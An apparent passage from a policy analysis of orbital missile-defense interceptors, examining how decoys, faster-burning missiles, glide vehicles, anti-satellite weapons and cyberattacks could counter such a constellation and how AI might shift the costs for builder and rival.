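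The rival can also test its decoys in advance. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of Edward Geist's book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, explains that a state trying to protect its nuclear weapons knows their strengths and weaknesses better than its opponent does. It can test countermeasures against its own simulation of an attack, while the opponent has to plan without knowing how that state will respond. Geist thinks AI would be most useful for developing these countermeasures. Similarly, a rival with its own infrared sensors and radars could measure a warhead and a decoy side by side, then use AI to search simulated decoys for ones its own software could not distinguish from a real warhead.

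The practice would be imperfect, because the rival does not know exactly what the builder's sensors record or how its software distinguishes warheads from decoys. A decoy that exploits a quirk in one program may not work against another. But the more alike the warhead and the decoys are, the less the rival needs to know about the software.

Geist's book is mainly about finding submarines and mobile missile launchers. He gives two reasons why more data and computing power will not expose them reliably. First, some information is wrong, and a computer cannot work out which sources to trust from more data, however much it has, because that data may be wrong too. Second, the work of fitting all the observations into one consistent picture can grow faster than the available computing power. Lin adds that the second limit applies to the worst cases, and that solving ordinary cases or finding approximate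 answers may be enough for a commander.

Geist's second reason applies only weakly to decoys. The builder is already tracking the objects and has to decide whether each of a few hundred or a few thousand is a warhead, a computation well within reach of modern computers. His first reason applies fully, because the rival makes everything the sensors see.

Geist also imagines AI systems that actively deceive, which he calls "fog-of-war machines." Karadeniz (2025), in another review titled *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, counts them among the book's most inventive ideas. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's view with that of Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who think the prospect of superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming strike. If Geist is right, AI could instead help nuclear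 deterrence survive.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, treats hiding versus finding as one of the four competitions. It recommends that the US military look for ways to use AI that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience." This supports Geist's emphasis on deception, but not independently, since he cowrote the report. The report describes its assessment as preliminary and covers warfare in general.

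*Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, a 2021 Australian Department of Defence paper on sea, land and air warfare, describes AI as better and much faster than people at finding items hidden in clutter, but also as easy to fool. It sums up AI's near-term use as "find and fool."

AI could weaken one of the attacker's advantages, which is that the defender has to commit to a design first. This was true of the hardware that Sessler and colleagues studied, and is still true of sensors in orbit. But the defender can rewrite the software that tells warheads from decoys at any time, while the attacker's decoys may sit inside missiles for years. Pimpale expects the state with better AI to respond to countermeasures faster than its opponent can devise them. That works if the defender learns what the decoys look like, from spies or flight tests. Otherwise, it would be updating its software based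 on a guess, and would not find out whether the update worked until a nuclear attack.

### Why midcourse interception from orbit brings the problem back

Interceptors are put in orbit mainly to hit missiles in the boost phase, before they release their decoys. Even then, the defender has to tell some decoys from real missiles. Wright (2026), in *Space-based Missile Defense*, notes that the bright exhaust plume shows only roughly where the missile is, so the interceptor still has to find the missile's body in time to hit it. Wright adds that the United States and the Soviet Union studied or developed ways to release rocket-propelled decoys late in the boost phase. These decoys cost much more than balloons because they need their own rocket motors. The defender would also have to commit its interceptors before it could recognize an unarmed booster.

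The Pentagon and its contractors now also want orbital interceptors for the midcourse phase. Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now* (2026), written by two MIT physicists, explains that this phase is appealing because it would require far fewer satellites per target. An interceptor would have perhaps 15 minutes to reach its target, compared with less than three in the boost phase. The physicists object that midcourse interceptors would face the same decoys as ground-based ones and cost much more, partly because the satellites would need replacing roughly every ten years.

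Decoys can erase the advantage of intercepting in midcourse instead of the boost phase. For each missile launched from Hami, the absentee ratio is about 248 satellites in orbit if a 4 km/s interceptor has 160 seconds to fly, as in the boost phase. With 15 minutes, as in midcourse, the same formula gives roughly eight satellites for each target, though it ignores how high warheads climb. But the builder needs those eight for every object it has to shoot at. If a missile releases one warhead and 29 decoys that the builder cannot tell from it, the builder needs about 250 satellites, which cancels the saving. With 100 such decoys, the builder needs about 840, more than three times as many as in the boost phase.

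Good discrimination would reverse this result. If the builder could correctly flag 99% of warheads and mistake only 1% of decoys for warheads, a missile with one warhead and 100 decoys would require about two shots, or 17 satellites. That is about a fifteenth of the boost-phase fleet, a larger reduction than the tenfold fall in hardware costs that Pimpale forecasts. The builder would still have to pay for the lasers or other sensors needed for such accuracy, and would not fire at one warhead in a hundred.

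## How much would AI help a rival build faster-burning missiles and maneuvering warheads?

AI would probably help a rival build faster-burning missiles and maneuvering warheads sooner, but the rival doesn't need AI to build them. American engineers worked out in the 1980s how to make a missile's motors burn out faster, and Russia and China already have weapons that maneuver. If the missiles at Hami burned for 100 seconds instead of 190, the defender would need almost five times as many interceptors in orbit. A tenfold saving on satellites and launches would then shrink to a twofold one.

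### Why burn time matters more than release time

An interceptor can fly only for the missile's burn time minus the release time, and the number needed in orbit rises steeply as that interval shrinks. With a 4 km/s interceptor and a 30-second release time, the Foreign Policy Research Institute model gives about 248 interceptors in orbit for each missile at Hami. For its hypothetical North Korean missile, which burns for 100 seconds, it gives about 1,411, or 5.7 times as many. Part of that difference comes from the North Korean missiles' much smaller launch area, so the table applies the same formula to Hami alone to isolate the effect of burn time.

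| Burn time | Interceptors per missile | Interceptors for all 110 missiles | Up-front cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 seconds | 248 | 27,319 | $118 billion |
| 160 seconds | 370 | 40,700 | $175 billion |
| 130 seconds | 608 | 66,900 | $288 billion |
| 100 seconds | 1,181 | 129,900 | $559 billion |

The builder can offset some of this by reacting faster. Cutting the release time from 30 seconds to 15 shrinks the Hami constellation by 16% and the North Korean one by 32%. But the builder can save at most 30 seconds, while the rival could cut 90 or more from the burn. Even if the builder released interceptors the instant a missile ignited, a 100-second burn would still require 608 of them per missile, about two and a half times as many as the builder needs today.

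Faster interceptors save little money here, as at Hami. Against the four North Korean missiles, raising interceptor speed from 4 to 6 km/s lowers the cost only from $24.3 billion to $22.6 billion, and raising it to 8 km/s increases the cost to $34 billion.

A 100-second burn would also make stopping a missile more expensive than building the missile and its silo, even in the best case for the defense's builder. At the prices Pimpale forecasts for satellites and Starship launches, stopping one more Hami missile would cost about $43 million, less than half the illustrative $100 million for the missile and its silo. With a 100-second burn, stopping it would cost about $200 million.

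Missile defense researchers have understood for decades that a missile's burn time affects how well boost-phase defenses work. A US study from 1985 and 1986, *Reduction in coverage of KEW (kinetic energy weapons) boost-phase-intercept system*, weighed shorter burn times and slower release against faster interceptors and lower orbits. The American Physical Society's *BPI Executive Summary and Findings* concluded that boost-phase defense against long-range missiles "hinges on" the missile's burn time and the interceptor's speed.

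### What a faster burn costs the rival

A missile has to reach roughly 7 kilometers per second to send a warhead to another continent. Reaching that speed in 190 seconds takes an average acceleration of about four times gravity, compared with about seven times for 100 seconds and about twelve for 60 seconds. A faster-burning missile also reaches high speed at a lower altitude, where the thicker air heats it more. It therefore needs a stronger structure, and the extra weight reduces the payload unless the missile gets bigger.

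Published estimates of the weight penalty for a faster burn are small. In a 1990 reply to Canavan and Teller, Garwin wrote that a solid-fuel missile with a 100-second burn would be only 5% heavier, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. In the same letter he estimated that the Soviet Topol burned for 180 seconds, and Russian data later put the figure at 186. That supports his judgment about missiles in general, although estimating an existing missile's performance is easier than predicting a new one's.

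Other estimates are a minute or less. *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense* (Bethe, Garwin and colleagues, 1984) cites a report written for the Fletcher Panel, which the Defense Department set up to evaluate Reagan's missile defense plan. According to that report, a missile could finish burning and release all its warheads within 60 seconds while giving up no more than 20% of its payload. The panel did not necessarily endorse that estimate. *Booster Characteristics*, a chapter of a 1984 background paper from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that a missile about the size of the American MX, which burned for three minutes, could burn out in less than a minute if it carried 25% less payload.

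The same chapter described fast-burning versions of the Midgetman, a small single-warhead missile that the United States was then studying. One would burn out in 50 seconds rather than the ordinary Midgetman's 220. It would weigh 22,000 kilograms with its decoys, compared with 19,000 for the ordinary missile, according to a table that Bethe and colleagues adapted from Office of Technology Assessment work. *Booster Characteristics* estimated that missiles of every version would cost $10 million to $15 million each if the government bought 1,000. That is roughly $30 million to $45 million in today's money, near the bottom of the $30 million to $500 million range given earlier for a Chinese missile and silo.

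Bethe and Garwin opposed Reagan's program, so they had a reason to make countermeasures look easy. But the Office of Technology Assessment reached nearly the same answer using studies done for the Defense Department, which was running the program. A larger weakness is that all these estimates describe hypothetical missiles. In 1984, Bethe and colleagues expected boost phases to last less than 100 seconds by the time the defenses were ready. The United States never built those defenses, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute researchers still call their own 100-second missile notional. Without interceptors overhead, a state gains little from accepting the weight penalty of a faster burn. The designers of the MX ignored boost-phase defense, which is partly why the missile burned for so long.

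In 1991 the director of the US missile defense program argued that interceptors costing $2 million to $3 million each, including launch, were a reasonable trade even against the solid-fuel, single-warhead Topol, according to an appendix that Garwin (1991) attached to a letter to Congress. The Foreign Policy Research Institute formula doesn't support this for a dense missile field such as Hami, where each missile would require about 113 satellites with 6 km/s interceptors. At the director's prices, those would have cost $226 million to $339 million. His claim could hold only if the missiles were much more spread out or did not launch together.

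The comparison is even worse for the builder if China switches to faster-burning missiles. Replacing all 110 missiles at Hami with ones that burn for 100 seconds would cost China $11 billion, assuming it paid the full $100 million for each even though the silos already exist. The builder would have to spend another $442 billion to keep the same coverage, about 40 times as much. If developing the missile cost China a further $50 billion, the ratio would still be about seven to one.

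### Burning out in under a minute

If a missile's motors burned for 60 seconds, 4 km/s interceptors could not reach it in time, however many the builder deployed. With a 30-second release time, each would have 30 seconds to fly and would cover 120 kilometers. The satellites orbit at 300 kilometers or higher, and the motors would stop at an altitude of 80 to 90 kilometers, so even an interceptor directly overhead would fall about 90 kilometers short. An 8 km/s interceptor could reach the missile only from almost directly above it.

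Bethe and colleagues gave another reason. If the missile burned out inside the atmosphere, friction with the air would blind the interceptor's heat-seeking sensors.

The builder would gain a little, because a fast missile clears the clouds sooner. A missile that reached 85 kilometers in 55 seconds at constant acceleration would clear the clouds at 7 kilometers after about 16 seconds instead of 30. The system needs another 15 seconds to identify it, so the release time is about 30 seconds, the figure used above.

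A fast burn also has a drawback for the rival, because it ends at 80 to 90 kilometers, where the air is still too thick to release warheads precisely or deploy light decoys. According to *Booster Characteristics*, the missile needs another 10 to 15 seconds to climb from 90 to 110 kilometers, and during that time it is still a single target carrying all its warheads.

### Releasing the warheads separately

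Most missiles with several warheads carry them on one platform, called a bus, which adjusts its course and releases them one at a time. The MX bus would have worked for almost eight minutes after the missile's motors stopped. An interceptor that hits the bus early destroys every warhead still on it.

The rival can avoid this by giving each warhead, or each pair, its own small platform. The platforms all separate as soon as the motors stop, and after that an interceptor can destroy only one or two warheads. *Booster Characteristics* called these platforms "microbuses" in 1984, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute calls them independent post-boost vehicles. Their added weight reduces the payload, but the institute's researchers expect states trying to overcome orbital interceptors to accept this.

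Separate release would remove the extra 100 seconds that the researchers gave interceptors against the Sarmat. That would roughly double the constellation the builder needs, even if Russia did not shorten the burn.

Russia has already taken steps toward both faster-burning missiles and separately released warheads. According to reports in 2000, it designed the Topol-M to burn much faster than its predecessor, the Topol, to complicate defenses. In 2017 it tested the separate release of warheads. The Foreign Policy Research Institute researchers identify the missile in that test as a Topol-M, but the post they cite, by the analyst Pavel Podvig, calls it a Yars. Some analysts also believe that China's DF-61, which it recently showed in a parade, releases its warheads separately, but they infer this from how China names its missiles, which is thin evidence.

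### What glide vehicles add

A glide vehicle launches on a missile like an ordinary warhead, then drops back into the upper atmosphere and glides toward its target, steering as it goes. Even a small turn can make a midcourse interceptor miss. If a vehicle moving at 6 kilometers per second turned by five degrees, ten minutes later it would be about 310 kilometers from its predicted position.

The air also protects a glide vehicle from orbital interceptors. Garwin calculated in 1991 that an orbital weapon descending to 100 kilometers would get so hot that using infrared or optical sensors would be difficult, if not impossible. He was discussing short-range missiles that never climb above that height, but the same heating would affect an interceptor chasing a glide vehicle at similar altitudes.

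None of this helps during the boost phase, because an interceptor that destroys the missile also destroys the glide vehicle it carries. Unusual routes don't help then either. Vladimir Putin has suggested that the Sarmat could reach the United States over the South Pole and so avoid much of the American warning and defense system, but a boost-phase interceptor would hit it before the route mattered. Glide vehicles counter midcourse defenses, so a rival facing boost-phase interceptors would shorten its missiles' burn times instead.

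Glide vehicles are also heavy. By Pimpale's figures, a Sarmat can carry 16 ordinary warheads or three Avangards, Russia's glide vehicle. Even if no defense could stop an Avangard, a Sarmat carrying Avangards would get more warheads through only if a midcourse defense stopped more than 81% of the ordinary ones. If the defense also stopped half the Avangards, that threshold would rise above 90%. There is little evidence that any defense can tell warheads from decoys, so a rival has reason to buy some gliders as insurance but not to convert its whole force.

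A cheaper way to reduce a missile's time in space is to fly an ordinary missile on a depressed trajectory, which is lower and flatter than usual. The Foreign Policy Research Institute researchers note that this shortens the missile's range and puts more heat and stress on it. They think it would be especially useful for submarine-launched missiles, which can start closer to their targets.

### What AI would change

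AI should help the rival most with work that engineers do on computers, such as simulating motors, predicting how a glide vehicle heats up, and writing guidance software.

But if Pimpale is right that AI is further along in software than in mechanical design, it would help the builder more than the rival here. An interceptor depends heavily on sensors and software, while a fast-burning missile depends mainly on structure and propellant, which AI handles less well. Glide vehicles fall in between, since they need both heat-resistant materials and good flight control. AI could also help the builder track them, because a glider loses some speed with every turn, which narrows the range of places it can reach.

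These are all expectations. The measured speedups described earlier come from software development, so any speedup factor for missiles or glide vehicles is a guess.

AI would probably speed up the rival's physical work much less. Factories have to mix solid propellant, cast it into motor casings, let it harden and inspect it for flaws. AI could help find the flaws, but the propellant would take just as long to harden. AI can't supply the plutonium or enriched uranium that new warheads need, but a state that only replaces its missiles can reuse the warheads it has.

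Flight tests also limit how much AI could speed up missile development. Putin presented the Sarmat in March 2018, and Russia carried out its second successful test of the missile in May 2026, after several failures. Better simulation might have caught some of the faults on the ground, but a government would still want to see a new missile fly several times before relying on it for deterrence.

Production may take longer than design. Neither Russia nor China publishes how many long-range missiles it makes each year, but outsiders can count silos. China's three new fields, which analysts discovered under construction in 2021, have 320. China can therefore carry out a large nuclear building program without advanced AI, but digging silos is different from making missile motors. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI could achieve a breakout, meaning the ability to disarm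 its rival, in two to five years. To replace the missiles at the Hami field alone in that time, China would have to build between 22 and 55 a year. Public information doesn't show whether its factories could do so. Any silos that are still empty would make the job easier, because China could fill them with faster-burning missiles instead of replacing existing ones.

AI would save the rival little money compared with what the shorter burn costs the builder. At $79 million each, which is the illustrative $100 million minus the $21 million assumed earlier for the silo, 110 new missiles for the existing silos would cost about $8.7 billion. AI that made them ten times cheaper would save $7.8 billion, less than 2% of the extra $442 billion that the builder would need at today's prices. Even if AI cut all the builder's costs tenfold and did nothing for the rival, the builder would still have to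 spend another $44 billion, about five times what the rival spent on its missiles.

A rival with weak AI could therefore still shorten its missiles' burn, given enough time. Pimpale expects Russia to be in that position, relying on open-source models several years behind the best. A defender with better AI might keep up with new decoys by rewriting its software, but physical limits constrain its responses to a shorter burn. Faster interceptors need heavier rockets, and satellites in lower orbits meet more air and fall sooner. Pimpale concedes that the ability to survive a strike and retaliate "tends to be much easier to maintain than proactive defense."

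The builder's best response to a faster burn would be to give up on the boost phase and attack the warheads during midcourse. A short burn gives the rival no protection there, and it leaves less spare weight for decoys. The fast-burning designs of the 1980s could still carry some decoys, but if the builder learned to recognize them, for example with lasers that nudge each object, the rival would need better decoys or more missiles. Faster-burning missiles would shift the contest to telling warheads from decoys, where AI could matter far more to both sides.

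## Does AI make an interceptor constellation easier to attack?

A rival doesn't need AI to open a brief gap in an orbital defense. At today's prices, China could destroy the interceptors within reach of Hami for about $3.3 billion, after the builder had paid $118 billion for the constellation. Wearing down the whole fleet in peacetime would be a bad bargain for China, because each weapon would cost about seven times as much as the satellite it destroyed. If AI cut the cost of both sides' hardware by 90% and launch prices didn't change, a weapon and a satellite would cost about the same. AI might matter most in cyberattacks, but the builder can use it to find flaws in its own software first.

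### Where the 40-to-1 estimate comes from

The best-known estimate comes from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which invented Brilliant Pebbles. Speed (1990), in *ASATs vs. Brilliant Pebbles*, compared the cost of those satellites with the cost of small ground-launched rockets that would destroy them by collision. He put the advantage at 40 to 1 or more in the rival's favor, using this formula:

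exchange ratio = S ÷ (β × A)

S is what the builder pays for one satellite in orbit, A is what the rival pays for one weapon, and β is the share of the fleet within reach of the rival's missiles. Speed set S at $2 million, A at $500,000 and β at 10%. At that value of β, the builder has to buy ten satellites for every one the rival has to destroy.

The 10% includes interceptors that would arrive while a missile was already releasing its warheads. Speed thought only 1% or 2% could arrive before the missile's motors stopped, which would raise the ratio to 200–400 to 1. He also assumed that every weapon hits and that the satellites have no defenses.

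The weapon is cheap partly because it doesn't have to go into orbit. By Speed's figures, a rocket needs about 9.7 kilometers per second to put a satellite into orbit at 500 kilometers, but only about 3.5 kilometers per second to lift something straight up to that height. A rocket that only goes straight up can be about a seventh of the size for the same payload.

His price for the weapon is much less certain. He doubled a rough estimate of $250,000, which gives about $1.2 million in today's money. The Foreign Policy Research Institute researchers, who cite the 40-to-1 figure, caution that the ground-launched weapons China and Russia have tested probably cost much more. Neither country publishes a price, but the US Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, which also hits its targets in space and costs nearly $30 million, can serve as a proxy. At that price, Speed's 40 to 1 falls to less than 2 to 1, and his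 200 to 400 falls to between 8 and 17.

### Opening a gap over one missile field

The main case Speed considered was a one-time attack to "punch a hole" in the defense. If 1,000 satellites in a fleet of 10,000 could reach Soviet missiles, the Soviet Union would destroy those 1,000 and launch its missiles through the gap.

The same calculation applies to Hami. The constellation has 27,319 interceptors, but only about 110 are within reach of the field at any moment, one for each missile. Destroying them with $30 million weapons would cost $3.3 billion, or $6.6 billion if China fired two at each satellite to allow for misses. The builder would have paid 18 to 36 times as much for that coverage as China paid to remove it.

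China would have to time the attack closely, because the satellites move at almost 8 kilometers per second and cross the area from which they can reach Hami in less than three minutes. Others then take their places. If China needed a minute to launch all its missiles, it would have to destroy about 160 satellites instead of 110. It would also have to launch its anti-satellite weapons before the missiles, which would warn the builder. The builder could fire interceptors at the rising weapons, but it could not then use those interceptors against the missiles.

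A gap in coverage helps a rival only if the rival uses it immediately. Researchers at the Foreign Policy Research Institute expect lost interceptors to leave thinner coverage in some areas rather than large holes, because the satellites follow different orbits. Afterward, the Hami fleet would be 0.4% smaller, and its builder could replace the losses for less than $500 million.

This makes the tactic less useful for retaliation than for a first strike. If only ten of the Hami missiles survived an attack, all 110 interceptors overhead could target those ten. To get even one missile through, China would have to destroy more than 100 interceptors using weapons that had also survived the attack, and Pimpale expects few of those weapons to survive.

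### Wearing down the whole fleet

Speed thought the Soviet Union was more likely to attack in peacetime, shooting down satellites one at a time while the United States replaced them. Soviet leaders could call this self-defense, since the satellites would be passing over their territory to disarm them. The absentee ratio gives the rival no advantage in such a war, so the cost ratio is S ÷ A. At Speed's prices, it was 4 to 1 in the rival's favor.

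At today's prices, the result reverses. A satellite for the Hami constellation costs $4.3 million in orbit, about a seventh as much as an SM-3. The table shows how AI could change both kinds of attack, assuming every weapon hits. A ratio above 1 favors the rival.

| Assumption | Satellite in orbit | Ground-launched weapon | Ratio for a gap over Hami | Ratio in a war of attrition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
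| Today's prices | $4.3 million | $30 million | 36 | 0.14 |
| Satellites at the CBO's $22 million, today's launch price | $25 million | $30 million | 207 | 0.83 |
| AI cuts both sides' hardware costs tenfold, today's launch price | $3.1 million | $3 million | 260 | 1.04 |
| AI cuts both sides' hardware costs tenfold, launch at $500 per kilogram | $0.49 million | $3 million | 40 | 0.16 |
| Builder alone has AI, Pimpale's prices | $0.17 million | $30 million | 1.4 | Less than 0.01 |

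If both sides have equally good AI and launch prices stay where they are, AI helps the rival in a war of attrition. AI would barely reduce the cost of launching satellites, while the rival can avoid that cost by using weapons that never enter orbit. If launches become cheaper, the constellation's builder keeps most of its advantage.

In the last row, the builder has much better AI and very cheap launches, and even opening a gap in the fleet costs the rival almost as much as the fleet cost the builder. That still might not protect the fleet, because China could afford to spend $3.3 billion to get its missiles through, whatever the fleet cost.

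AI could speed up the design of an anti-satellite weapon's guidance software and the planning needed to send more than 100 weapons at different satellites within minutes. It would speed up production less, and neither China nor Russia publishes how many of these weapons it has. A state that already has a working weapon gains less from faster design than one starting from nothing. China began testing one of its systems in 2005 and destroyed an old weather satellite with it in January 2007, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Chinese Direct Ascent Anti-Satellite Testing* (2024). The foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) cites reports that China may have a new ground-launched interceptor.

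### Lasers, orbital weapons and nuclear explosions

Soviet scientists planned for most of these attacks in the 1980s. Researchers at the Foreign Policy Research Institute describe a published Soviet list that included ground-launched weapons, ground-based lasers and space mines, which are satellites that wait near a target and then explode. Senior Chinese diplomats and military specialists reportedly said China would copy this approach, which they called the "Andropov solution."

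Destroying satellites creates debris that can hit anyone's spacecraft. The 2007 Chinese test left 3,536 trackable pieces at an altitude of 865 kilometers, where they will stay for decades. Debris from interceptors at 300 to 500 kilometers would fall much sooner, but the rival would still have a reason to prefer other methods. The Center for Global Security Research at Livermore (2025) sees Chinese strategy shifting toward "soft-kill" weapons, which disable satellites without smashing them and so carry less risk of escalation. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that 13 countries are developing anti-satellite capabilities, but that only non-destructive ones are being used in current wars.

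Russia built a mobile laser called Peresvet to dazzle satellites that might photograph its mobile missiles. Its defense minister said in 2019 that at least five missile divisions had it. China has fixed laser sites and probably a mobile version. Such lasers could also blind interceptors, and an interceptor blinded for three minutes is as useless against a boosting missile as a destroyed one. AI could help aim the beam, correct for distortion by the air and choose which satellite to target next. But a laser deals with one satellite at a time and can't work through thick cloud, so the rival would need many lasers to cover a field like Hami.

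Lasers are better suited to wearing satellites down. Gregory Canavan, who had argued alongside Teller that Brilliant Pebbles would be worth their cost, made this point in *Notes on Space, Satellites, and Survivability* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 1991). A laser on the ground never runs out of ammunition, and generating more power there is far cheaper than launching more shielding. He called lasers "a formidable attrition threat" in the long term. Microwaves might do similar damage. At a conference in March 2026, a US Space Force intelligence official said a recent Chinese paper described a powerful ground-based microwave weapon for use against satellites (Werner 2026, *Space Force officer shares intelligence on threats to space systems*).

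In the same note, Canavan considered space mines the main threat from orbit, because other orbital weapons would usually be in the wrong place. AI could help a mine approach and follow its target without constant control from the ground. A rival that chooses when to attack needs mines beside only the 110 satellites that will be over Hami at that moment. But to be able to retaliate at any time, it would have to follow all 27,319, and launching that many mines would cost about as much as launching the constellation, unless the mines were much lighter. There is also less evidence that China or Russia has built mines than that they have maneuvering satellites able to carry explosives.

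A nuclear explosion in orbit avoids these problems. The pulse would damage satellites within line of sight, and the radiation left behind would gradually damage others as they passed through it. AI would add little, because the weapon needs no precise aim and Russia had long-range rockets and nuclear warheads decades ago. Rivals hold back because the explosion would also harm their own satellites and those of their friends. China has launched more than 1,000 satellites in the past decade, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Final Frontier* (2025), so it has far more to lose than it once did. North Korea has much less to lose, and it announced in February 2026 that it would develop "special assets" for attacking satellites. The Foreign Policy Research Institute researchers would not be surprised if these included a nuclear weapon.

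### How far to trust the Chinese simulations

Chinese researchers have published many studies of how to attack large constellations, most of them about Starlink. An Associated Press review published by Fortune (2025) found dozens of papers, with ideas that included laser-armed submarines and attack satellites with ion thrusters. The papers show what Chinese scientists are thinking about, but they aren't evidence that the military can carry out such attacks.

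In one simulation, Chinese satellites approached nearly 1,400 Starlink satellites within 12 hours (Chen, *Chinese scientists simulate 'hunting' Starlink satellites in orbit*). This took only 99 satellites (NDTV, *China Tests Strategies To Counter Starlink Satellites Amid Taiwan Tensions*). But approaching a satellite is much easier than disabling it. Each Chinese satellite would have to visit about 14 targets, so it would need a reusable weapon. Twelve hours is also far too slow to open a gap that lasts three minutes. The 1,400 satellites are 13% of Starlink's current total of about 10,500. If China disabled the same share of the Hami constellation, about 95 of the 110 interceptors over the field would remain.

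The second simulation, by researchers at Zhejiang University and the Beijing Institute of Technology, tested jamming. They modeled a constellation of 10,000 satellites over an area the size of Taiwan, according to Gizmodo's *China's Simulated Attack Shows How It Could Jam Musk's Starlink Over Taiwan*. Jamming the whole area took at least 935 coordinated airborne jammers, NextGen Defense reported. The researchers used public data on Starlink's orbits, as Kratos' *Distributed jamming and the implications for commercial space* explains, but those data don't show how SpaceX would change the satellites' signals once the jamming started. Operators do adapt, as when SpaceX worked with the Ukrainian government to shut out Russian troops who were using Starlink in Ukraine.

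The jamming result also applies poorly to interceptors. The simulated jammers cut off user terminals on the ground, but an interceptor needs only tracking data and an order to fire, which other satellites could pass to it. Brilliant Pebbles would have worked entirely on its own after launch. That independence would protect interceptors from jamming but remove the last chance for a person to stop them from firing.

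### Using up the interceptors

The rival can also get the builder to waste its interceptors. Researchers at the Foreign Policy Research Institute imagine China regularly launching research rockets whose exhaust looks to an infrared sensor like that of a DF-31's first stage. Each false alarm might use up an interceptor, especially if the system fires automatically.

Whether it is worth launching an unarmed booster to draw off an interceptor depends on timing, as it does with ground-launched weapons. In peacetime, a $20 million booster costs China almost five times what the constellation's builder pays to replace the interceptor, so the booster would have to cost less than $4.3 million for China to come out ahead. In the minutes before a real attack, the same booster is well worth its price because it removes one of the 110 interceptors overhead.

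The rival could also launch real missiles from silos, wait for the satellites overhead to use up their interceptors, then fire mobile missiles from a place farther along the satellites' path. Researchers at the Foreign Policy Research Institute think careful design of the constellation could counter this. AI could help the rival find such sequences by simulating many of them, and the builder could run the same search to find weak points in its coverage. But the builder has to guess where the mobile launchers will be, while the rival can work out the satellites' positions from radar.

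### Can numbers protect the fleet?

Builders usually answer that thousands of cheap satellites make poor targets. Chinese military analysts seem to agree. According to a RAND study described in Space Insider's *Chinese Military's View of Starlink as a Weapon*, they see large constellations as built to survive attack. CNAS (2019) reported that some analysts expected such constellations to offer much greater advantages in wartime than in peacetime.

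This argument is strongest for communications. If Starlink lost a tenth of its satellites, its users would have a somewhat slower connection. An interceptor fleet has to be complete over one place at one moment, so 110 losses there matter more than 10,000 elsewhere. A large fleet can therefore absorb gradual losses well but is still vulnerable to a gap in coverage.

Canavan responded to the gap problem by arguing that satellites can be toughened, and can dodge and release decoys when an attack begins. He compared them to American fighter pilots in Vietnam, many of whom survived missiles by jamming, dropping flares and turning hard once they knew a missile was coming. He estimated that, with moderate use of these methods, attacking even the older, heavier interceptor designs would cost two to ten times as much as defending them, and attacking Brilliant Pebbles would cost even more.

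Speed had examined the same methods a year earlier and doubted that any would clearly be worth its cost. Soviet radars could track a satellite as it maneuvered and redirect the weapon to a new intercept point. Small defensive rockets would have to detect a tiny, cold object and would cost nearly as much as the interceptors they protected. Decoys looked better, but to save half of the satellites under attack in a fleet of 10,000, each satellite would have needed about 185 one-kilogram decoys, at a launch cost of more than $27 billion. He added that a more detailed analysis might reverse his conclusion.

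Cheaper launches have since improved the builder's position. After inflation, the launch price per kilogram that Speed assumed is almost nine times SpaceX's commercial price. If his other costs stay the same, his formula now gives about 85 decoys per satellite and a launch cost of less than $4 billion.

The two men disagreed mainly about whether the weapon could pick out the real satellite in time. Canavan pointed out that critics who thought interceptors could not tell warheads from decoys should not expect a small mine to tell a satellite from decoys. That is a fair reply for an attack lasting minutes, but in a war of attrition the rival has weeks. Speed suggested launching a cheap dummy to make the satellite release its decoys, watching until air drag separated the light decoys from the heavy satellite, and only then firing a real weapon. AI would help the rival tell them apart, but the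 method depends mostly on waiting.

AI should help the builder most with dodging attacks. Thousands of satellites would have to notice an attack, work out which of them were in danger and move without colliding, faster than people could direct them. But each maneuver uses propellant, and carrying more propellant adds launch weight. The builder would also need to protect the fleet over its whole life. The Atlantic Council notes that the CBO's $1.2 trillion estimate includes nothing for defending the interceptors, while the Space Force has requested $22 billion for "space control" in 2027 alone.

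### Finding software flaws

AI's progress in cyberattacks is easier to measure than its progress in any of the engineering described so far, because researchers can run the attacks in a simulation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs such tests on AI models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has two levels for cyber capability. A model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or if it can automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can do the same against many of the best-defended systems without human help. Neither the tests nor the levels are specific to satellites.

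Attackers already target space systems. Samson and Brett count 161 cyber operations against the space sector in the Russia-Ukraine war between February 2022 and March 2025. Some were clumsy, as in 2022, when a pro-Russian group called for an attack on a Finnish satellite company but published the address of a European Space Agency website. AI could speed up both the work of identifying targets and the search for flaws in their systems. The Secure World Foundation's report describes communications satellites that don't encrypt their data and possible attacks through open-source software.

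A flaw in the interceptors' software would be far more dangerous than a ground-launched weapon. If all 27,319 satellites ran the same program, an attacker could use one flaw to disable the whole fleet instead of attacking each satellite over Hami.

But the builder can look for flaws first. It has the source code, can test the satellites before launch, and can repair all of them with a single update. A rival has to steal the code or probe the satellites from outside. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender finds nearly all the flaws if both sides search hard enough. AI makes thorough searching easier, so it should eventually favor a builder that uses it.

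Several things could undermine that result. Attackers could get in through the builder's updates or suppliers, and Golden Dome's prototypes come from 12 firms. Flaws in the hardware would stay in orbit until the satellites were replaced. The builder could also never be sure it had found every flaw.

The rival has a similar problem. It can't test an attack on the real fleet without revealing it, and the builder might fix the flaw the day before a war. A government that depends on retaliation would be reckless to rely on cyberattack alone when it can buy missiles that burn out faster. The builder's leaders would have to weigh the same uncertainty before a first strike, because if they had missed a flaw in their software, every missile that survived the strike could get through.

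## Would the rival have comparable AI in time to respond?

China would probably have comparable AI in time, because its best models trail American ones by about seven months, and a builder would need several years to launch an orbital defense even with AI. Russia has almost no AI industry, so it would depend on models that other countries publish or share. For either rival, testing and producing new missiles could take much longer than designing them, and AI would speed up those steps less than design.

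### How far behind Chinese models are

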